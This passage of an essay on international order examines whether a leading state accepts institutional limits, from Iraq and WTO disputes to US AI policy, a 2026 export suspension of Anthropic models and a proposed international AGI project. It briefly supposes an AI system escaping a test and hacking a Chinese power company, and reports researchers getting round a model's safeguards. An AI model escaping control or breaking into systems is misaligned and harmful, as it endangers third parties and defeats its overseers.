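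So the Council did not stop the war. It is harder to judge whether it made the war more difficult or expensive. Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground troops attack from its territory, and a UN mandate might have changed some votes there. Other countries paid for most of the 1991 war against Iraq, which the Council had authorised, while the United States paid for most of the 2003 war itself. But the 1991 war followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and Kuwait's rich neighbours had their own reasons to contribute. The lasting damage to American standing in the Council was small. In May 2003 the Council voted 14 to 0 to recognise the authority of the United States and Britain as occupying powers, as Brooks and Wohlforth would expect.

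Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* explains why a powerful state would go to the Council. Because the members have varied interests, foreign governments and their publics can learn from their approval about the state's intentions and the likely consequences of its policy. This partly answers Schweller. Approval is informative only if the Council might have refused it, so a leading state can gain from an independent body that cannot stop it, and it loses that gain whenever it acts without approval.

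Iraq was also outside the American order. Glaser (2019) criticises the concept of a liberal international order for concentrating on relations among members and neglecting their relations with other states. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq but used neither force nor sanctions against France and Germany, which had opposed the invasion. A constitutional order should produce this kind of restraint among its members, though Schweller could attribute it to shared interests. Such restraint offers little protection to a state outside the order.

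The same American government gave way to an institution later that year. In March 2002 Bush had put tariffs of up to 30 percent on many kinds of imported steel. The European Union and other exporters challenged them at the World Trade Organization and won the final appeal in November 2003. The European Union then prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush removed his own in December, more than a year early. American manufacturers that used steel had also wanted the steel tariffs removed. The steel ruling entitled a large trading partner to retaliate, whereas the Council's refusal to approve the invasion gave nobody a practical way to punish it. Much less was at stake over steel, so Stone's argument also fits.

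### Restraining a leader and outliving it

After 2016 the United States turned against the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals and had ruled against it over steel. American officials complained that the body had exceeded its powers. They blocked the appointment of new members until, in December 2019, it had too few to hear a case. The rules required every government to agree to each appointment, so the United States broke none of them. In 2020 the European Union, China and other WTO members agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration.

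| American action | Did the institution stop it? | What happened to the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the exchange of dollars for gold, 1971 | No | Fixed exchange rates collapsed, but the IMF found other work |
| Steel tariffs, 2002–3 | Yes, once the European Union could retaliate | The WTO went on hearing appeals until 2019 |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | No | The Security Council soon dealt with the United States again |
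| Leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, 2017 | No | The other eleven countries went ahead without it |
| Blocking WTO appeals until they stopped in 2019 | No | Some members built a substitute |

The table overstates the weakness of institutions because it lists only open clashes. Nobody records the tariffs or wars that officials dropped early because a rule stood in the way. Even so, three of these institutions kept going, at least in part, after failing to stop the United States, so an order can survive after its leader stops cooperating without ever having restrained that leader.

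The Trans-Pacific Partnership shows why the difference matters to Ikenberry's argument. Twelve countries signed the trade agreement in 2016, but the United States withdrew in January 2017 without ratifying it. The remaining eleven signed a revised version in 2018 and suspended about twenty provisions, many of which the United States had requested. In the algebraic model of the leader's choice, q was the chance that the order survives the leader's decline and still gives it a benefit of B a year. A leader that expects its future governments to withdraw should therefore assume a lower q, even if it is confident that the institutions will last, because it would not receive B from an order that continued without it under new rules.

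The years since 2025 come closer to Schweller's test than the 1990s did, because the American lead has narrowed. In 2011 Stone described how economic weight had moved to China, India and Brazil, and how the United States had begun to work through the G20, which includes them, instead of the smaller G7. He predicted that as its power declined, the United States would have to act with more restraint to keep international organisations legitimate, though he thought the result would also depend on how often it was tempted to intervene.

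The record so far does not fit that prediction well. In *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, Kahler (2026) describes disruption of long-established institutions and norms, caused partly by the defection of major powers. This counts against the kind of lock-in that matters most to weaker states, in which rules hold the leader more firmly as they age. But Kahler also reports persistent resilience. Economic integration has continued, and he thinks it steadies the old order, if only weakly. He expects any restored or new order to come from cooperation among middle powers, regional institutions, or networks of officials, companies and private organisations, which suggests that others may keep parts of the order going without the leader's help.

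Kahler's account also makes it hard to blame everything on American choices. Large organisations that decide by consensus were already slow, and the Doha round of trade talks had failed. Rising countries wanted more influence than the older members would give up. By convention, an American still heads the World Bank and a European the IMF. Ikenberry sees such lasting privileges as the leader's return on its investment. But they also give countries without them a reason to look elsewhere, so they may weaken the order they were meant to preserve.

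Nau's explanation has gained some support. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance alarmed many Europeans with a speech at the Munich Security Conference. Christoph Heusgen, a German diplomat and the conference's outgoing chair, said afterwards that Europe and the United States might no longer share the same values. One reaction to a speech is weak evidence, but Nau would expect a constitutional order to become unreliable after the kind of change Heusgen described.

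Before any of this happened, Ikenberry (2019) considered in *Reflections on After Victory* how his argument stands up to the Iraq war and the rise of China. He writes that the book was published in 2001, in "what now seems like a different era". If leaving institutions does become more damaging with time, as his theory holds, a government that leaves old ones should lose influence, and its successors should want to return. Schweller would expect the government to lose little influence, and any return to depend on whether its successors' interests had changed. A few years are too short to show which prediction is right, since partners take time to find other suppliers and protectors, and no American election has yet shown whether voters will reward or punish the break.

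## What could a state leading in AI bind itself to, and with whom?

The Iraq war and the steel tariffs suggest that a promise restrains the strongest state only as far as breaking it would hurt that state. A state leading in AI can decide how much breaking a promise would hurt by choosing what to promise, to whom, and with what penalty. In late 2026 that state is the United States. In September President Trump said it led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November he suggested that no other country was close to the United States or China, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

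The table lists six things the leading state could agree to, roughly in order of how much freedom each would cost it.

| Option | What the leader gives up | What it could still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Some secrecy after an accident | Everything |
| Shared testing | Some knowledge of its models and methods | Release, withhold or use any model |
| Guaranteed access | The right to cut off foreign users at will | Build new models and decide what they are for |
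| Equity for outsiders | Part of the profits | Everything, if the shares carry no votes |
| Joint decisions | Sole control over an agreed list of questions | Everything not on the list |
| One joint project | Separate national development | Only what the project's rules allow |

Access and a share of the profits are benefit-sharing, and joint decisions are power-sharing. Testing becomes power-sharing if a company needs the foreign testers' approval before it can release a model. The order is rough because the terms of each agreement matter. A guarantee of access with a heavy penalty for breaking it would limit the leader more than a joint board the leader can always outvote.

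### Talks with China

After Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The announcement used the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would call for a message or what each side would have to tell the other.

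Even a vague arrangement of this kind could be useful. Suppose an American company's AI system escaped from a test and broke into the computers of a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing would have to guess whether the break-in was deliberate, and a call from Washington might stop them from retaliating. A channel for such calls does not restrict the United States, which can stay silent whenever it likes, and it needs no enforcement because neither government wants to fight over an accident.

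In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to go a step further and exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would share methods but not models, so a Chinese official who knew how American laboratories test for dangerous abilities would still not know what any particular American model could do.

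Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached an understanding about AI in war, which Bessent described on television the next day. No written statement from the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent said humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. These promises differ, since a drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first but probably not the second.

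The Chinese account of the conversation was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was much narrower, but the White House put it in writing and an official Chinese summary repeated the point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Shenzhen talks produced no agreed text that either government could quote if it thought the other had broken its word.

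Competition went on unchanged. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the race. In May he had said he doubted that the two countries would be talking about AI if China were ahead. He wanted to put American practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

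Ikenberry's leading state also writes rules while it is ahead, but it accepts limits in return. Bessent did not mention any. Trump said more bluntly in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." By November he was willing to work with Xi on "moderate regulations", though not at the price of "trillions of dollars of value". He has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He seems more open to rules he negotiates with Xi than to rules an international body would write for both of them.

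### The June suspension

American allies can buy much more American AI than China can, but in June 2026 they found that they had no right to it. On 9 June, the American AI company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

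Three days later, the company received an order from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export control directive that suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

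The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models could find the same flaws, and says the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and it says the government's letter gave no details, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. It had already approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June, while Anthropic was still discussing access for others, including foreign partners.

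Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, which was closer cooperation than anything Bessent offered China. Yet the order covered British citizens as fully as Chinese ones. Testing had given British officials information about the model but no say over who could use it.

The order was not a complete surprise inside the government. Officials had earlier considered banning foreign nationals from working on such models as part of an executive order on AI, but the idea never reached a draft, according to a source quoted in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI, another American company, to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners.

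No government will promise to leave a dangerous model running, so a guarantee of access would have to allow for suspension in a real emergency. The United States could still promise that any suspension would apply to Americans on the same terms as to citizens of its treaty partners. Officials would then have to answer to their own voters and companies each time they suspended access. Something like this happened by accident in June, when American customers lost access along with everyone else only because the company could not check nationality. Their complaints may have helped end the suspension quickly.

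The United States could offer a stronger guarantee by putting a copy of the model in an ally's own data centres, where Washington could not switch it off. But it would then be sharing power as well as benefits, because the ally could remove the safeguards or use the model in ways the United States opposed. The ally's copy could also be stolen.

### The "Intelsat for AGI" plan

The philosopher William MacAskill describes one possible joint project in detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which the United States held most of the votes until 1973. He expects many of the details to be wrong but includes them so that others can criticise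 them. He only tentatively prefers the plan to well-regulated private development.

Members of the project would agree to stop training frontier models outside it. Under the draft treaty, anyone who wanted to use more than 10^27 FLOP, a count of the calculations used to train a model, would need the project's permission. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill wants it to be far enough ahead to pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without another developer overtaking it. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling AI that far exceeds human abilities.

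Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a project that the United States would run from day to day, with other governments influencing only a few decisions. The series presents this as the core idea because it makes the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

The project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement among the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The founders would fund the project in proportion to their shares.

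| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | The plan does not settle this |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Only if a country buys it |

The page suggests that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much, the United States would pay $520 billion and the eight other founders would pay a combined $150 billion.

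A country would be in good standing if it had not trained a frontier model without permission or attacked a member. It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Half of the 10 percent would be split equally among countries and half by population. If the project paid out $100 billion in a year, each country would get roughly $27 million plus 60 or 70 cents per inhabitant. India would receive about $1 billion. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would receive over $2,000 per person.

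This is benefit-sharing, and it would give these countries almost no power. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board, and even India's reserved share would be about 1 percent. As a penalty, members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries not in good standing. Gruber's warning about institutions that states join only because staying out has become worse applies here, so a long list of members would not prove that the terms were fair.

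### Counting the votes

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and what values it should have. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

If all the equity carried votes, the United States would have 52 percent and would need another 14.7 points to reach the two-thirds required for a major decision. The other eight founders together have 15 points, so they could supply the missing votes only if nearly all of them agreed, though votes from other countries could make up for a founder that refused. The nine founders together would have 67 percent, just enough to pass a major decision against everyone else. The United States could block any major decision by itself, because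 all the other holders together have only 48 percent.

But companies would not have votes, and presumably unsold shares would not either. If only voting shares are counted, the American portion of the total is larger.

| Who votes | Voting shares | American portion | Extra points needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every share | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Founders, countries in good standing, and countries that buy 12 points | 89 | 58.4% | 7.3 |
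| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States would hold two-thirds of the vote by itself if the voting shares fell to 78 or fewer, which could easily happen. Suppose only countries in good standing can vote. If other countries bought at most one of the 23 points and companies bought the rest, the American government would need no other votes. If the reserved 10 percent also carried no votes, the same would be true even if other countries bought as many as 11 points.

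The rules could also count the non-voting shares in the total. Then, if no other country voted, the founders' 67 points would barely exceed the required 66.7, and any founder with more than a third of one percent of the total could block a major decision. The plan leaves this open, so the voting shares could give New Zealand a veto or not restrain the United States at all.

In the cases where the United States has two-thirds by itself, only the founders' consent binds it. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need five of the other eight, and any four could stop it. The four chip-supplying countries could do this together, as could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This is a real limit, comparable to the early Intelsat rule under which the Americans needed at least one European vote for important decisions. But it depends on several close allies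 refusing an American request at the same time, which they may be reluctant to do while they rely on the United States for their defence.

The draft treaty in the plan's appendix requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, but not the founders' consent. This is probably a slip in a rough draft, but the effect would be large. Amending the treaty counts as a major decision, so if companies held most of the shares for sale, the United States could rewrite the whole agreement by itself. The list of major decisions does not include permitting large training runs outside the project, so on a plain reading the United States could use its 52 percent to license its own companies and refuse everyone else. The list also covers when to deploy a model but not when to withdraw one, so the project might not have prevented a suspension like the one in June.

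In MacAskill's proposal, the founders would have votes and also physical safeguards, such as kill switches in the data centres and model weights divided among them. The arrangement would be temporary, like the first Intelsat agreement, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. The Europeans did well out of the second Intelsat negotiation because the American lead in satellites had shrunk by then. To do as well, the other founders of an AI project would need the leading state's advantage to shrink before the permanent terms were negotiated.

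### Where China and Taiwan fit

China is not a founder in this plan because MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. Taiwan is not a founder because its presence among the founders would make China less likely to join. Both could become ordinary members, with Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei.

This is hard on Taiwan, which would lose its place among the founders for the sake of a Chinese membership that may never happen. The plan counts the chip-supplying countries as natural founders because their role gives them power over AI development. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so by that standard Taiwan has a stronger claim than any of the four.

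The offer to China is not attractive either. China would have to stop training its own frontier models unless the project allowed it. In return it could buy shares, advanced chips and some influence. Even if it bought all 23 points for sale and had every reserved vote on its side, it would control 33 percent, just under the third it would need to block a major decision. China would probably decline, because it has the second-strongest AI industry in the world and would be giving up its independence in AI for a minority stake in an American-led organisation.

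If China stayed out, the project would lose much of its purpose. MacAskill wants a monopoly on AGI so that the developers can slow down. If Trump is right that the lead over China is a year or more, they could pause for several months without China, but with a lead of three months they could hardly pause at all. The members would no longer race one another, but they would still be racing their most important competitor, which might also fear that the project was meant to dominate it. MacAskill concedes that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict, and that a project run by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China.

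He still prefers the smaller group because he thinks it is more feasible, less prone to deadlock in the Security Council, and less likely to make concessions to authoritarian governments. He also expects democratic governments to insist on checks within the project, since each will fear domination by the others. That is a reason to include several democracies, and it does not rule out giving China a limited say. But a Chinese veto over deployment could stall the project as Soviet vetoes stalled the Security Council. Access to the project's research would also help China if the agreement later collapsed.

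The better case for including China therefore supports a separate agreement with it. Allies could share one project and its decisions, while the United States and China agreed on a few limits that each could check, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs. The INF Treaty worked this way for three decades without the two sides sharing a command or a laboratory. China would need something substantial in return, however, and Beijing would see a ceiling that froze the American lead much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to preserve an American advantage.

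### What middle powers can ask for

Middle powers, countries with some influence but little control over frontier AI, have the most to gain from an international agency. Supporters of such an agency often take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres did in June 2023. The IAEA never had authority over American weapons plants, so a close copy would monitor the countries behind in AI more closely than the leader. The UN General Assembly agreed in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, but neither can inspect a company or delay a model. Trump's hostility to "globalist regulation" makes a stronger body unlikely while he is in office.

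These countries could also turn to China. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). A government that can get models and training from Beijing has a little more room to bargain with Washington, though it may only be exchanging one dependence for another.

MacAskill suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States. Together they could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI, bar their citizens from working on American projects, or build a rival system, as Europeans built Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers. He admits that such threats are far from current politics but thinks they would become more likely if governments believed AGI was close.

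Some of this leverage already exists. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which American AI companies depend on. But if the Dutch government withheld the machines, it would hurt its own largest technology company and quarrel with the country that guarantees its security. A threat that damages the country making it is more believable when the demand is small. Washington would give up much less by promising equal treatment in any future suspension than by granting a vote on deployment, and the eight other proposed founders could ask for that promise without waiting for a joint project.

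## Do the victors' reasons apply to a state leading in AI?

If allies ask the United States for equal treatment in a suspension, or for votes on when to deploy a model, its officials will want to know what they would gain by agreeing. In Ikenberry's account, the victors of great wars accepted limits because they expected their lead to fade, wanted other states to cooperate willingly, and found coercion expensive. An American government with a temporary lead in AI has all of these reasons to some degree, but their importance has changed since 1945.

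### How far ahead is the United States?

Researchers measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months or in test scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many test results into one index. Every leading model on that index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch reports how many months Chinese models have trailed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also measures the gap in months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) uses figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, which gives the performance gap as a percentage. The state-run China Daily does the same in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes a joint American and British government assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026.

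| Source | Period | Gap between American and Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the year before |
| American and British governments, in CFR | Kimi K3, mid-2026 | About 6 months, in cyber capabilities |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
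| ChinaTalk | Late 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Judged by percentage scores, China seems to have almost caught up, but the gap in months has hardly changed. One likely reason is that tests become too easy. If an American model scores 97 on an old test and a Chinese model scores 94, they look nearly equal, but the Chinese model may be half a year behind on harder work. Judgements of Kimi K3 differed in the same way. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that it practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model for a fraction of the price, but the two governments judged it to be six months behind.

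None of these measures supports Trump's claim of a lead of a year or more. American companies often hold back their best models for months before release, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's average, bringing it to only nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks export controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

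Governments without frontier companies of their own also care about the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anybody can download. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in October 2025. So a government with enough chips can run a model about four months behind the best, and Washington cannot take it away.

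### A short lead can last

A seven-month gap means that a rival needs seven months to match a particular American AI model. The United States could stay seven months ahead for thirty years, even if each new model lost its advantage within a year. In the algebraic model of the leader's choice, *d* is instead the yearly chance of losing first place altogether. With the numbers used there, binding was the better choice when *d* was above about 3.5 percent.

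The record since 2023 is only weak evidence about the value of *d*. The United States kept first place on Epoch's index for three full years. The probability of that would be 0.99³, or 97 percent, if the yearly chance of losing first place were 1 percent, and 0.8³, or 51 percent, if the yearly chance were 20 percent. An official who began by thinking yearly chances of 1 and 20 percent equally likely should now favour 1 percent, but only by about two to one.

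Computing power is a better reason to expect the lead to last. ChinaTalk reports that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter controls on them, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also finds that China struggles to make enough chips and that the software for them is unreliable.

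Older forecasts show how hard this is to judge. In 2023 Schneider and Mittelsteadt, in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, expected any American edge in algorithms to be "fleeting at best". That was roughly right if a seven-month lead counts as fleeting. They also thought China was perhaps a year or two from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's, unless the United States tightened its controls. The United States did tighten them, and China still has not caught up in chips.

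Copying explains much of why the gap between American and Chinese models is so short. Chinese companies train their models to imitate the answers American models give to millions of questions, a technique called distillation. ChinaTalk reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that having 16 times the computing power should put American companies about 13 months ahead, based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past. The institute estimates that distillation closes about half of that lead, which leaves roughly the gap that Epoch observes.

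The same estimate shows roughly how much slowing down would shorten the American lead. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would lose about three months, or half of their present lead. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would take away much of the American lead but probably not all of it. Waiting longer to release new models could shorten the lead even less, because Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to copy them. If that is right, the United States could accept some limits without an agreement with China and probably stay ahead. Other governments would still have only its word that it would keep to those limits.

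The United States could lose its lead in AI for financial reasons, even if it doesn't lose it for technological ones. In October 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt published an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) summarises and Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) partly translates into Chinese. They describe American and Chinese control of AI as a new kind of empire, and argue that empires more often exhaust themselves than fall to a challenger. They think a great power can combine any two of technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare, but can hardly combine all three. In 2024 the American government paid about $881 billion in interest on its debt, more than the $874 billion it spent on defence.

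They also recall HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship of 1906 so advanced that it made the rest of Britain's fleet obsolete and let Germany compete almost from a fresh start. A new way of building AI could make America's stock of chips obsolete in the same way. The essay is better at listing ways a state could decline than at judging how likely each one is. Debt also usually weakens a state over decades, which is much slower than the pace of change in the AI industry.

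### What other countries can refuse

The United States needs partners to build AI at all, whereas in 1947 it wanted them to buy its goods and resist communism. *AI and Grand Strategy*, written by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the United States cannot easily bring home the chip-making skills of its suppliers in East Asia and Europe. No leading American industry depended on an ally that much in 1945, though reliance on allies for uranium ore came close.

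China can also withhold supplies. According to CSIS, it controls 98 percent of the world's gallium and processes 90 percent of rare earth minerals, and it briefly restricted exports of critical minerals during a trade dispute. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Programmable Mutter), the political scientist Henry Farrell describes how the United States has softened its threats to persuade its adversaries not to cripple parts of the American economy. Neither side can now coerce the other without risking harm to itself, although each is trying to find other suppliers.

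Talent is harder for other governments to withhold. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers and that the United States attracts the most talented. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014. Tugendhat and Ahlberg complain in *The Two Empires of AI* that DeepMind's British staff now serve American priorities and that their work would fall under American export controls in a crisis. The United States gained those researchers without giving the British government any say, and it could lose them only slowly, through visa rules or better offers elsewhere.

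The United States needs foreign sites for data centres less than it needs foreign machines. According to Segal, in May 2025 it had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China had 15 percent, leaving 10 percent for everyone else. The Gulf states do offer cheap energy and plenty of capital, and American companies made large deals there during Trump's visit that month.

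AI customers have more choice than Western Europe had in 1947. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, moved most of its work to a Chinese model and cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000, according to El Financiero. The founder said he would use Anthropic if cost didn't matter. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* argues that smaller models running under a country's own laws may outlast better ones that depend on a foreign company and its government.

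The United States therefore has a strong reason to offer the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan something in return for their consent, because they could do real damage by refusing to cooperate. It needs the consent of India or Kenya much less to stay ahead, and would need it only if it wanted most of the world to follow its rules.

### What export controls cost

Export controls are the main way the United States coerces China over AI, and they have held China back where governments enforce them. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the American and Dutch governments have kept the most advanced chip-making machines out of China since 2019, and that the United States now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

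Evasion is widespread, however. This year Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for games and design, that fall just under the legal limits. Smugglers put a made-up brand on banned chips, and one network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. The largest channel has been renting servers abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding their training data. They planned to train a model on about 300 servers they had rented there and fly home with it. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The American rules of November 2026 on foreign data centres should reduce the renting, but it is too early to know by how much.

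The United States has needed foreign governments' help to close these gaps. After it threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export them, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. In that case a threat worked with little effort. But the Dutch government could relax its ban on selling machines to China, and the United States would find it much harder to enforce its controls if it were also quarrelling with the Netherlands.

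Lost chip sales to China have cost the American economy little so far, because chips are scarce and other customers buy whatever China cannot. The larger risk is long-term. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that export restrictions work for a while but encourage rival suppliers, which tend to stay once they exist. Beijing seems to see an opportunity to build up such suppliers. When the United States approved sales of one of Nvidia's best chips in January, the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect Chinese chip-makers.

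Ikenberry's point about enforcement costs applies, with a qualification. The United States can coerce a rival for some years, but only with help from allies, so coercing the allies too would undermine the effort. The June suspension was a small example of how that could happen. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt draw a similar lesson from older empires. They argue that the most durable ones worked informally with local elites, while those that relied heavily on violence seldom lasted.

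### Where the comparison with the victors breaks down

The United States has not defeated China. In 1945 it could expect ruined countries to recover and narrow its lead. Its lead in AI comes from chips, capital and private research, and nobody can predict from these when rivals will narrow it. China has abundant electricity, and Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt judge that it is ahead in robotics and industrial automation. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions against a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese companies, so the failure of one Chinese company would not end China's challenge.

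There has also been no peace conference to make every state settle at once. Ikenberry's weak states signed early partly because waiting hurt them, but a government that can download a fairly good model today suffers less by waiting. The leader can wait too, because another summit always follows and its officials can hope their lead will be larger by then.

Private companies hold most of the knowledge a treaty would cover. According to Segal, the American government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while private investment in AI had passed $109 billion in 2024. After a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, even while its model supported American operations in Iran. A president who promised other governments access to American models would need power over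 the companies that make them. Congress solved this problem for satellites by creating Comsat, but no established industry stood in its way then, whereas controlling AI would mean taking decisions away from some of the richest companies in the world. The companies sometimes want more restraint than the state does. After several alarming incidents, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed some kind of slowdown, but El Financiero reports that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed willing to follow.

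AI also spreads quickly, so the leader gains less by sharing it. In 1946 the United States could have offered Moscow nuclear knowledge that the Soviets took three more years to put to use. Most governments could match today's best American models within months by downloading a free one. The United States could usefully offer early access, chips, or a say in decisions instead.

Inspectors would have a harder job than in 1946, when they could have started with uranium mines, because a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt suggest limits on models that can carry out cyberattacks or design biological agents, with standards that a model must meet before release, but accept that this would be hard to monitor. Data centres and chips are easier to find than files, so an agreement would probably have to count them instead. The Institute for Progress'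 *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends building a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify, and developing ways for American intelligence agencies to monitor computing power on their own. If these methods worked, a promise about the size of training runs would be much easier to trust.

Finally, the present American government is less willing to bind itself than Truman's was. An interviewer in Noema's *America Is In A Late Republic Stage Like Rome* describes a "sovereigntist" America that does not want a rules-based system that takes other countries' interests into account. Ferguson replies that a liberal international order never existed after 1945, only two rival empires. The postwar record only partly supports him, but officials who believe that their predecessors never really bound themselves will see no precedent for doing so with AI.

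### What Americans propose

Much of the American disagreement rests on a forecast of how easily rivals will catch up. Some people expect rivals to imitate every breakthrough quickly, while others think catching up will become slower and costlier. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author Feldman describe both views in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, reposted in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

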